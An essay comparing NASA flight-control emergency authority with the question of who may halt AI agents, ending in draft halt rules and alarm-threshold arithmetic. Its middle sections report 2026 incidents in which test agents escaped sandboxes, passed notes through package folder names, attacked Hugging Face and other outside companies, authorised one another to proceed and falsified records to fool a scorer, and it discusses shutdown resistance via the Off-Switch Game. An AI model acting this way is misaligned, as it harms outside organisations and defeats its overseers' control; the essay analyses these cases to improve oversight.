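These decisions all depended on a crew willing to carry them out. The crew of Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, was less willing. NASA badly needed the flight to succeed. Smithsonian magazine (2018) recounts that George Low, the Apollo spacecraft programme manager, had suggested two months earlier that a successful Apollo 7 should lead straight to a flight around the Moon. Houston therefore kept adding tests whenever a system was working well. Kranz thinks this helped make Wally Schirra, the commander, so bad-tempered.

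Schirra also had a cold. He refused to make a planned television broadcast before the crew had finished testing a rendezvous, and Astronomy's *Apollo 7* quotes him telling ground controllers, "I refuse to foul up our time lines this way." He later gave way on the broadcast. A more serious dispute came towards the end of the flight, when the crew said they would not wear helmets for re-entry. The new helmets had no opening, so the men could not pinch their noses to relieve sinus pressure, and they feared damage to their eardrums. According to Niiler, NASA wanted the helmets on in case the cabin lost pressure. The crew left them off and landed safely on 22 October 1968, eleven days after launch.

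Both sides were arguing from the crew's safety, so a mandate to protect it could not settle the dispute. The safe landing doesn't show who was right, because the danger that worried NASA never arose. Houston also had very little power to enforce its view. It could not physically make the astronauts wear their helmets. *Chariots for Apollo* records that Schirra had already announced his retirement, so the threat of trouble after the flight carried little weight with him. Kranz jokes that everyone wanted to cut off Schirra's communications for a while, but doing so would have removed the help that Mission Control existed to give.

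The Apollo 11 rules later gave the commander his own power over crew safety. Even without such a rule, the flight director needed the crew's consent for anything only they could do.

### STS-51-F: overriding an automatic shutdown

NASA kept flight directors and specialist controllers for the Space Shuttle, and a launch in 1985 tested how they handled an automatic system that stopped an engine by mistake. Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had a computer that would shut it down if a fuel pump seemed to be overheating. Two sensors made of very thin platinum wire measured the pump's temperature and had to survive extreme heat. Johnson Space Center's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) reports what happened when the sensors failed.

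One of the two sensors on Challenger's centre engine failed three and a half minutes after liftoff. A little over two minutes later, the other gave a false high reading and the computer shut the engine down. Brian Perry, the controller following the trajectory, worked out that the Shuttle could still reach orbit on two engines. Cleon Lacefield, the flight director, ordered what NASA called an abort to orbit, and the crew began dumping 4,400 pounds of fuel to save weight. All this took 25 seconds from when the engine shut down. The team had practised a very similar failure three days earlier.

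Shortly after the eight-minute mark, a sensor failed on a second engine, and that engine's other sensor gave a reading close to the shutdown limit. Jenny Howard, the controller for the engines, had the same readings as the engine's computer. But she knew that Challenger had just passed the point at which it could lose another engine, reach Europe and still drop its fuel tank safely. "Flight, limits to inhibit," she called. Lacefield immediately had the instruction passed to the crew, who switched off the automatic shutdown. Challenger reached orbit, and NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* describes the mission as successfully concluded.

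Howard's call may have prevented a second false shutdown. Before shutting the engine down, the computer needed three successive readings above the limit, taken a second apart, and then had to check whether they were believable. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, praised Howard and said the call could have saved the Shuttle, but he said it was very difficult to know whether the sensor would have shut the engine down.

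The newsletter describes Howard's call as a gamble because the crew would have depended on her noticing in time if the pump had really overheated. She used the override sparingly. When the first engine stopped, the system automatically suspended the shutdown limits on the other two. Howard had the limits restored at seven minutes, once Challenger could reach Europe on a single engine. She asked for them to be suspended again when losing an engine had become more dangerous than running one that might be too hot.

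The shutdown of the first engine also shows why Apollo's rule on abort requests called for two independent indications of a failure. NASA's mission report says both temperature readings were above the limit, but the newsletter says the computer had already rejected one of them as faulty. Either way, the evidence came from sensors of the same design exposed to the same heat. Measurements of a valve's position and of the pressure of the fuel leaving the pump showed that the pump was working normally.

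### Apollo 1 and Columbia: nobody stopped to find out

Fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee inside their spacecraft during a ground test on 27 January 1967. The test had already run into communications problems, and another test two days earlier had gone worse. The following Monday, Kranz told his controllers that they could have said "This isn't right. Let's shut it down", but none of them had. He said everyone knew that the pure oxygen in the cabin was dangerous, but they had become complacent after using it on every earlier flight. He was trying to rally his staff, so the speech is not a neutral finding about the cause, but it shows that a senior controller saw the disaster partly as a failure to use a power they all had.

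Foam insulation broke off the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing. The Shuttle was lost on 1 February with its seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers had worried about the wing and wanted pictures of it in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired a group that studied launch images, took the request to Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager and former flight director who knew how to ask the military for help. Hale agreed to explore it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), whose account Spaceflight Now reproduced, counted this as the first of three separate requests and found at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

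NASA never got the pictures. The New York Times (2003) reported that the agency withdrew one informal request and that a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer from an Air Force surveillance agency. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. The subject came up at a managers' meeting on 22 January, ten days before the loss, but according to CBS News, Ham said nobody there mentioned having asked for images. If she is right, the engineers' worry never reached the person with the authority to act on it.

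The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed "blocked or ineffective communications channels, flawed analysis and ineffective leadership", in a passage quoted by Spaceflight Now. It also described intense pressure to deliver a section of the space station by a fixed date. Spaceflight Now also published the board's finding that, even without the missing pictures, the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the effect on the Shuttle's heat protection. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome.

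Unlike the controllers on Apollo 12, Columbia's managers had days to decide, but they had no obvious alarm, so somebody had to insist on finding out whether there was a problem. The board recommended that taking images of the shuttle in orbit be "a standard requirement" for every flight, according to Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003). An engineer with a doubt would then no longer have to persuade a manager to look.

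### A record made mostly of successes

Kraft adds to the impressive list of flights that somebody chose not to stop. On Apollo 14 a faulty switch sent a false abort signal to the lunar module's computer. Within two hours, engineers on the ground had written a program to ignore it, and the crew landed on the Moon. On Apollo 16 the manager of the spacecraft programme thought a fault in the main engine's backup steering would end the mission, but tests showed that the system was safe to use, and that crew also landed.

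These cases may overstate how often experienced people know when to carry on. Nearly all the accounts come from NASA or its staff, and Kranz and Covington's appeared in a volume called *What Made Apollo a Success?* People like to retell bold decisions that worked. If Howard had switched off the limits on an engine that was really overheating, we would probably know the flight as a disaster and study her call as a mistake. An unnecessary abort is harder to recognise because nobody sees how the flight would have gone.

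Some good outcomes also owed a lot to luck or generous engineering margins. During an uncrewed test of the Saturn rocket in 1968, two engines failed and the rocket eventually reached orbit while thrusting backwards. Kranz says "by all rights" the team should have called an abort, but the remaining engines were still running, so they just watched.

The training for Apollo 11 probably gives a better idea of how often such judgements go wrong, because people remembered the failures as well as the successes. In the last weeks before the flight, Kranz's team had the same mandate and largely the same people as on the day of the landing, but they kept either waiting too long to abort and crashing, or aborting when the crew could have landed. At times they did so badly that Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin no longer wanted to train with them.

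## What changes when the supervised system is software

Armstrong and Aldrin had every reason to listen to Kranz's team, even if they lost patience with it, because a bad landing would kill them. An AI agent lacks that incentive because it has no life to lose. Its operator may be able to switch it off without its cooperation, but may also have to find hundreds of copies. In 2026 several agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and the records of those break-ins give some idea of whether software is easier or harder to stop than a spacecraft.

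### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before releasing its models, OpenAI tests how well they can attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents could install software from a shared package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some of those 198 may have had no solution.

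Agents stuck on these tasks turned the package service into a message board by writing notes into folder names. They then exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

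Many of the agents had already obtained their flags through a shortcut. They had read about the test online and concluded that its automatic scorer would reject flags obtained that way, and they were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed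 its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the message board was. Agents had built a new one by the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published this account on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, a day after an alert about a separate attack on its own infrastructure. It stopped the ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test from running at all. But nobody at OpenAI had halted the Hugging Face attack while it was going on, and many of the agents behind it, including its main coordinators, had finished their runs by the morning of 12 July.

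### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own cybersecurity tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same outside company had built all the tests. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and asked it to break into a fictional target and find a flag. Anthropic set no limits on where the model could look, and a configuration error had left the internet open.

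| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (the most aggressive of four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | The model lost access to the company's system |
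| An internal research model | Went looking for its target after the test shut it down, and broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon an impossible task, failed, and then broke into an outside system and collected passwords | The model used up its allowance of text |

As far as Anthropic reports, no person stopped any of these runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The company began reviewing 141,006 transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, but the runs had finished by then, some of them months before. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The July review also missed the fourth incident, from January.

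In July, Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, but it has since decided that it relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1 percent of its steps. Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part.

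These tests are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way, because the companies had asked the models to attack something and had removed many of the safeguards that protect their products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it found similar behaviour in simulated programming work, where Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in 59 percent of runs, though its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

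METR, which evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration error can't explain every case.

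### A crew and an agent compared

During an Apollo launch, the flight director could only ask for an abort, and the crew decided whether to carry it out. An operator who controls the computers has more power than the flight director did, because they can stop an agent's program or cut its network connection whether or not the agent cooperates. But an operator who can only type instructions depends on the agent to follow them, as the flight director depended on the crew.

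Anthropic measured how quickly such an instruction can lose its effect. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came directly before its next step, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns separated the two. Anyone relying on a written order to halt an agent would need to check that the agent is still obeying it.

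Apollo crews were careful with their spacecraft because they wanted to survive. A reckless agent puts other people's systems at risk but nothing of its own. In the 2026 cases, though, the agents didn't seem to care much about continuing to run. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents crashed or broke their own runs to gain information for the rest of the group. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command to end the task didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around it.

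These agents lacked a safe way to fail. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a command for abandoning the task and a promise that it would face no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Apollo's planners had likewise worked out ways for a crew to abandon a launch. A person is more likely to have to halt an agent that has an impossible task and no way to abandon it.

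A crew could also judge an order and refuse it, as the Apollo 7 crew did over their helmets. The astronauts knew who was speaking to them. On OpenAI's message board, one agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but the others carried on without them. If an agent accepts permission from other agents, a halt may not last long once one of them tells it to resume.

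An operator would also be unwise to trust an agent's account of itself the way NASA trusted a working gauge in the spacecraft, which could overrule the readings in Houston. To fool the scorer, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

Agents act quickly, and Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Some halts will need to work faster than a person can react, but speed was not the main reason nobody stopped these agents in time. Mythos 5 had decided by its 70th action to publish its package, but did not manage it until about action 1,400, after long detours looking for an email address and a phone number. OpenAI had two weeks between its June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face. A person who was watching,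 or who read the alert differently, would have had time to act.

The number of copies caused more trouble. A flight director had one crew to bring home, while OpenAI's staff had many copies to find. They reported by 23 July that they had shut down every job using the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. Stopping every copy would still not have removed what the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had stored in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, halting Mythos 5 after it published its package would not have withdrawn the package, which the public repository removed within an hour.

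When an Apollo crew lost radio contact, the commander took over responsibility for the mission and had to stay within its rules. The Claude models worked for hours without a person taking part, so they had no contact to lose. By default, an agent in that position continues. But an operator can use disconnection from the network as a halt, since it may remove most of the danger. Houston could not have cut off a crew without depriving them of help they needed.

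### Whose safety counts when nobody is aboard

Kranz's mandate protects the crew and the mission. Without a crew, only the mission is left, and a person who may take any action necessary for mission success has little reason to stop an agent that is making progress. In the 2026 incidents, the pursuit of success was the problem, because the agents attacked outsiders while trying to pass a test.

Users, outsiders and the operator could each take the crew's place in the mandate, but their interests often conflict. For example, halting an agent that is deleting customer records protects some customers but may inconvenience others. The operator can also be a victim of its own agents, as OpenAI was when its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. But an operator usually wants the work to continue, so it has reasons both to halt an agent and to let it run.

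Outsiders probably have the strongest claim. The astronauts had volunteered, understood much of the danger and could abort a launch themselves. Hugging Face had not consented, and it could defend its own systems but could not switch off OpenAI's agents. Apollo protected people on the ground by giving the Air Force's range safety officer a separate power to destroy the rocket. No outside body seems to have held a comparable power over these tests, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that members of Congress soon cited the attack in a bill.

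The person with the power to halt an agent has to consider how serious each harm is as well as who would suffer it, so putting outsiders first in every case would be too simple. If a hospital relied on an agent to schedule urgent treatment, suddenly shutting it down to spare a stranger some unwanted email would be a bad decision. The crew's safety was an unusually clear priority because three people in one spacecraft mostly shared the same fate. I can see no equally short phrase that would state the priority as clearly for an agent.

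Halting these tests would also have done little harm. Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would only have delayed a measurement, while an unnecessary Apollo abort could kill astronauts.

### When an agent has reason to accept a halt

A designer might hope to build an agent that accepts a halt for good reasons of its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this would happen. It starts from the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal afterwards. Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests.

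In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U, which may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U.

If the robot decides alone, it can expect at most max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the action's expected value. It gets this by acting if E[U] is positive and switching itself off otherwise. If it waits for the human, who allows good actions and stops bad ones, it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. This is always at least as large as max(E[U], 0), and it is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

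Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action when it would be bad. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably fine.

Now suppose the human chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. The advantage disappears at e = 1/3, and at higher error rates a robot devoted to the human's interests would do better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

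The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99 instead of 0.8, acting yields 9.7 and deferring to a perfect human yields 9.9. A human error rate of about 2 percent would then remove the advantage of deferring. An overconfident agent would therefore have a reason to bypass almost any real supervisor.

Supervisors also make some errors more often than others. A supervisor who approves everything brings the value of deferring back to 4, which is what the robot would get by acting alone. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on lessons from aviation, gives reasons to expect people to drift toward approving everything. It cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Pilots have also trusted autopilots too readily, and have taken over badly when they had not been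 following what the aircraft was doing.

The game covers only a single decision, puts no penalty on waiting, and makes the human the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, as its creators point out, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The game also treats switching off as harmless. If a halt did 5 units of harm, for example by leaving a database half merged, deferring to a perfect human in the first example would yield 7 instead of 8. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error, and describes the patterns in the original as typically unrealistic. The simple example here doesn't depend on those patterns.

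A bigger difficulty is that the robot in the game cares about the human's interests and remains unsure what they are, while the agents in the 2026 tests were mainly trying to complete tasks, and at least one became less doubtful as it went on. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250, it did so in about 15 percent. In one exchange it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, and when researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 2 percent or less.

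The game therefore describes a goal for designers, but operators have little reason to expect today's agents to defer. Making an agent as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little confidence in its own judgement becomes less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### Supervising agents like employees

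Timothy B. Lee thinks most of this is a familiar management problem. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he points out that people have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own ends. Organisations have developed many ways of limiting the damage, and Lee expects most of them to work on agents, some better than they work on people.

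His main example is the principle of least privilege, giving a worker access only to what the job requires. The principle is awkward to apply to employees, who do many jobs in a week. With agents, a company can create a separate copy for each task, put it in a sandbox with only the files it needs, and delete it if the results are poor. Software companies also record every change so they can reverse it, have experienced developers review new code, and try that code on a small share of users first.

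Lee doubts that approving each step works well. When he tried a coding agent, he often didn't understand the commands he was asked to approve, and he grew tired of the requests and gave blanket permission for many of them. He prefers that people review a complete proposal before anyone carries it out. If a factory takes months to build, a week spent checking the agent's blueprint adds little delay. He accepts that models can deceive their users, at least in contrived tests, but notes that organisations already have to guard against deceitful people.

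The Anthropic incidents give Lee considerable support. The company believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. OpenAI also had precautions it had not applied. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Lee had expected some organisations to supervise their agents badly.

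However, he also wrote that a company with a good sandbox doesn't need to watch an agent's actions closely, and the Hugging Face attack counts against that. A reader had objected beneath his article that a sandbox only works on an agent that can't hack its way out. In the attack, OpenAI's agents hacked their way out using previously unknown flaws.

The comparison with employees is also weaker for large groups of agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A manager who hires several hundred people can expect some to object, and perhaps to tell somebody. Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, so using more of them may not add much independent judgement.

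Lee's methods would make halts rarer and leave less to clean up after one, but they would not have settled whether OpenAI's on-call staff should have stopped the run on 27 June.

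## Deciding who may halt agents and on what evidence

OpenAI's on-call staff received a monitoring alert on 27 June and decided that the evaluation could keep running. Anyone drafting a power to halt agents should start with who makes that decision and how much evidence they need. The answers depend on each other, because a company can let many more people stop an agent if stopping it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

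### Choosing the holder

A single duty officer comes closest to the flight director. Everyone knows whom to call, the officer can train for the job, and nobody can claim afterwards that the decision was someone else's. But one person can be asleep, overloaded or wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Conditions of licenses* guards against absence by requiring someone with a senior operator's licence to be in the control room whenever a reactor is operating. NASA named successors instead. Under its *Definitions* (2011), part of the federal rules on Shuttle command, the pilot took over if the commander could not continue, followed by the other crew members in an order NASA set before the flight. A company that relies on one duty officer probably needs both a rota and a list of successors.

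Seniority is a risky way to choose the substitute. The NRC's draft guidance on emergencies, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), treated the senior operator as only the lowest-ranking person who could approve a departure from the rules. If more senior staff were available, the decision passed to them, even if they had no operator's licence and did not consult anyone who had. An industry template for security plans required the top official to get a senior operator's approval as well, but the regulator left companies free to choose. With agents, a vice-president who joins the call halfway through will usually know less about what the agent is doing than the engineer who has been watching it. A company could require the engineer's agreement when the vice-president wants to overrule her and keep the agent running, but requiring it for every halt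 would waste time.

Letting any one of several people halt an agent can be less safe than relying on one person. Suppose a lone duty officer has a 70 percent chance of noticing a fault and acting on it. Three people with the same chance, acting independently, would catch 97 percent of faults. But each may relax because two others are watching. If that cuts each person's chance to 30 percent, the three together catch only 66 percent, fewer than the lone officer. They will also halt more healthy agents, because the most nervous of the three can act alone. Apollo's planners reduced both problems by letting controllers at three consoles request an abort, each on different grounds.

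The best argument for letting any employee halt an agent is that any employee might be the first to see a fault. A clerk taking complaints may be the one who notices that customer records are vanishing. But people don't always use a power they have. By Kranz's account, any of his controllers could have stopped the Apollo 1 ground test, and none did. Letting every employee halt agents also means that a resentful employee, or anyone with a stolen password, could stop the company's work.

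An automatic monitor reacts within seconds, runs all night and isn't held back by fear of annoying a manager. It may be the only realistic choice to hold halt authority where an agent could do most of its damage before anyone reads an alert. But it acts only on what its designers thought to measure, and it can be wrong, as the computer on Challenger's centre engine was in 1985. Some agents may also try to deceive it, as OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their scorer.

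A company can combine these. A sensible draft would probably let the monitor and any employee pause an agent, and reserve more disruptive halts for the duty officer. It should also require the duty officer to respond to every alarm, if only by recording why the agent kept running, so that someone is always obliged to act.

### Shared responsibility in teams of agents

Psychologists have found that bystanders at an emergency often leave it to one another to help, a pattern known as diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the same pattern among AI agents working together.

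In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project-manager agent divided it among eight coder agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

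The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. Team agents that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. Across all models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the team's, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the analysis cannot prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

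The attempted remedies are more useful for choosing who should hold the authority to halt agents. Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder in some teams that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is roughly the any-employee option. This did not reliably close the gap, and neither did making coders refer their concerns to the project manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the average catch rate by 26 points, although it made almost no difference with one of the models. The most reliable remedy raised the rate by 32 points by combining a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

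The safety leads in this study were AI agents, not people. They could repair the team's work but could not halt anyone, and all the models came from Anthropic. The results were also weaker on a second task, a program for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score there by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, while the combination improved it by 8.5. Improving safety in the sepsis program also raised costs, because a program that catches more sepsis treats more patients. A person told to put safety first might likewise halt agents more often than is worthwhile.

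Still, the study gives some support for naming one duty officer and writing down in advance what that officer must protect. A company that runs teams of agents could reasonably appoint a lead agent too. But a lead that runs on the same model as its teammates may make the same mistakes they do, so it would be a poor replacement for the duty officer.

### Three emergency powers

US regulators have already written emergency powers for people in charge of dangerous machines. The table compares the pilot's power and the nuclear operator's with the power NASA gave the Shuttle commander. The first two come from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The pilot's is in *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, and the operator's is in the reactor licence conditions.

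| | Airline pilot (14 CFR 91.3) | Nuclear plant (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) | Shuttle commander (14 CFR 1214.702) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The pilot in command | The company that holds the licence, after approval by at least a licensed senior operator | The commander |
| When | In "an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action" | In an emergency, when public health and safety immediately need the action and no adequate lawful one "is immediately apparent" | In any flight phase, with or without an emergency |
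| How far | May break the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency" | May take "reasonable action" that departs from the licence or its technical specifications | "Whatever action is in his/her discretion necessary" for order, the people aboard, the vehicle and its payload |
| Who must know | The aviation regulator, in writing, if it asks | The NRC, within an hour | Nobody, under the section that grants the power |

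The texts let the pilot and the nuclear operator break rules, which is usually unnecessary when halting an agent. They are still useful to a drafter because they set out when one person's judgement may replace everyone else's plan.

The pilot's power is wide but lasts only as long as the emergency requires. *Emergency Procedures* (2015), from the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended one, which quickly returns the flight to ordinary supervision. The weakness is that the pilot owes a written report only if the regulator asks for one, so some uses of the power may never be reviewed.

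Regulators evidently don't think a person has to share the danger before they can trust her with emergency discretion. eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives a drone's remote pilot nearly the same power as a pilot on board an aircraft, in nearly the same words, although the drone carries nobody and its pilot is on the ground. An engineer who supervises an agent from her desk is in a similar position.

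The nuclear company's power to depart from the rules is the narrowest. The company can use it only if no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent, and a senior operator must approve beforehand. Elsewhere in the eCFR, the NRC requires notice as soon as practical and always within an hour, but the company does not have to wait for a reply. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memorandum from the NRC's secretary with the original proposal attached, explains that requiring the regulator's agreement would have moved the burden of safety from the company to the NRC, possibly to staff on site who were not qualified to judge. The same reasoning applies to a manager who wants to approve every halt. Newer reactor rules in the eCFR keep the power and also let a "generally licensed reactor operator" give the approval.

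The Shuttle commander's power had no such conditions. It covered everyone aboard, of any nationality, and the commander could restrain people or use physical force. NASA may have gone this far because a crew in orbit cannot call the police. Outside emergencies, the commander still answered to the flight director in Houston. NASA (2016) removed the Shuttle provisions and wrote rules for a "NASA Commander", and the current version of NASA's *Definitions* describes the mission as a round trip that can include an "extraterrestrial mission". The case for such broad power gets stronger as the crew gets further from help, and a duty officer with a telephone and colleagues nearby has little need of it.

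### An open grant or a list of triggers

The most obvious way to limit the power to halt agents is to list the events that trigger it. Whoever holds the power can apply a list quickly, even in the middle of the night, and a junior employee who follows it has some protection from blame. A reviewer can compare the decision with the record. For the agent that removes duplicate customer records, the triggers might include deleting twice as many records as forecast, or using a password that nobody issued to it. Statutes may add other triggers.

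However, a list covers only what its writers thought of. OpenAI's agents wrote notes to one another in folder names, which few people would have thought to include. Broader wording, such as "any unapproved channel between agents", would have covered the notes, but a list of triggers that broad starts to resemble an open grant.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted, exposed the limits of the NRC's own lists. The operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push cooling water into the reactor, because nitrogen might otherwise have entered the core. Chilk records that the plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. NRC regulations allowed no departures from a licence, and the Commission considered companies "understandably reluctant" to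 violate theirs.

The Commission's solution was an open-ended clause, but it acknowledged that the proposal gave companies little guidance on which situations qualified and gave its own staff no standards for deciding whether to penalise someone. It asked for comments on both points. An operator with a power this vague may hesitate because she can't predict how others will judge her, or she may use it to get round rules she finds inconvenient. The Commission tried to discourage such misuse by promising to review each use carefully. To reduce the fear of punishment, it proposed to take no enforcement action unless the company had behaved unreasonably in the circumstances.

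One commissioner, Gilinsky, also wanted a senior reactor operator to make the decision, because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. The final rule required approval from at least a senior operator. Similarly, a company should give open-ended power to halt agents only to people who know why its listed triggers exist, so that they can recognise a danger the list has missed.

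The best arrangement is probably a list with a narrow open clause behind it. For the company with the vanishing records, a draft might read:

> The duty officer must pause an agent when a listed trigger occurs. Without a trigger, the duty officer may halt an agent if someone faces serious harm, the danger leaves no time for consultation, and no listed response is clearly adequate. The halt may go no further than the danger requires. The duty officer must inform the head of operations within one hour.

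The condition about listed responses and the one-hour notice come from the nuclear rules, and the limit on how far the halt may go comes from the pilot's rules. "Someone" deliberately includes people outside the company. The clause uses "must" for triggers and "may" for everything else, so that a tired officer doesn't need courage to act on a danger the company has already discussed. But a mandatory pause makes sense only if the company has chosen its triggers well.

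### How strong an alarm has to be

A short calculation can help with that choice. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that a halt would avoid if it is real, and C the loss that halting causes whether or not the alarm is real. Letting the agent run carries an expected loss of p × L, so the holder should halt when p × L is greater than C. Equivalently, p must exceed C/L, so weak evidence is enough to justify a halt when C is small compared with L.

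Suppose an agent has a serious fault in 1 of every 1,000 hours of operation. A monitor catches 95 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of fault-free hours. Most of its alarms would be false. In 100,000 hours, the agent would have 100 hours with a fault and 99,900 without. The monitor would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so p is 95/1,094, or about 9 percent.

If a second, equally accurate monitor makes its errors independently of the first, both will raise the alarm in about 90 of the 100 faulty hours but in only about 10 of the fault-free ones. When both alarms sound, p is therefore about 90 percent. Apollo's planners had a similar reason for wanting two independent indications before an abort request.

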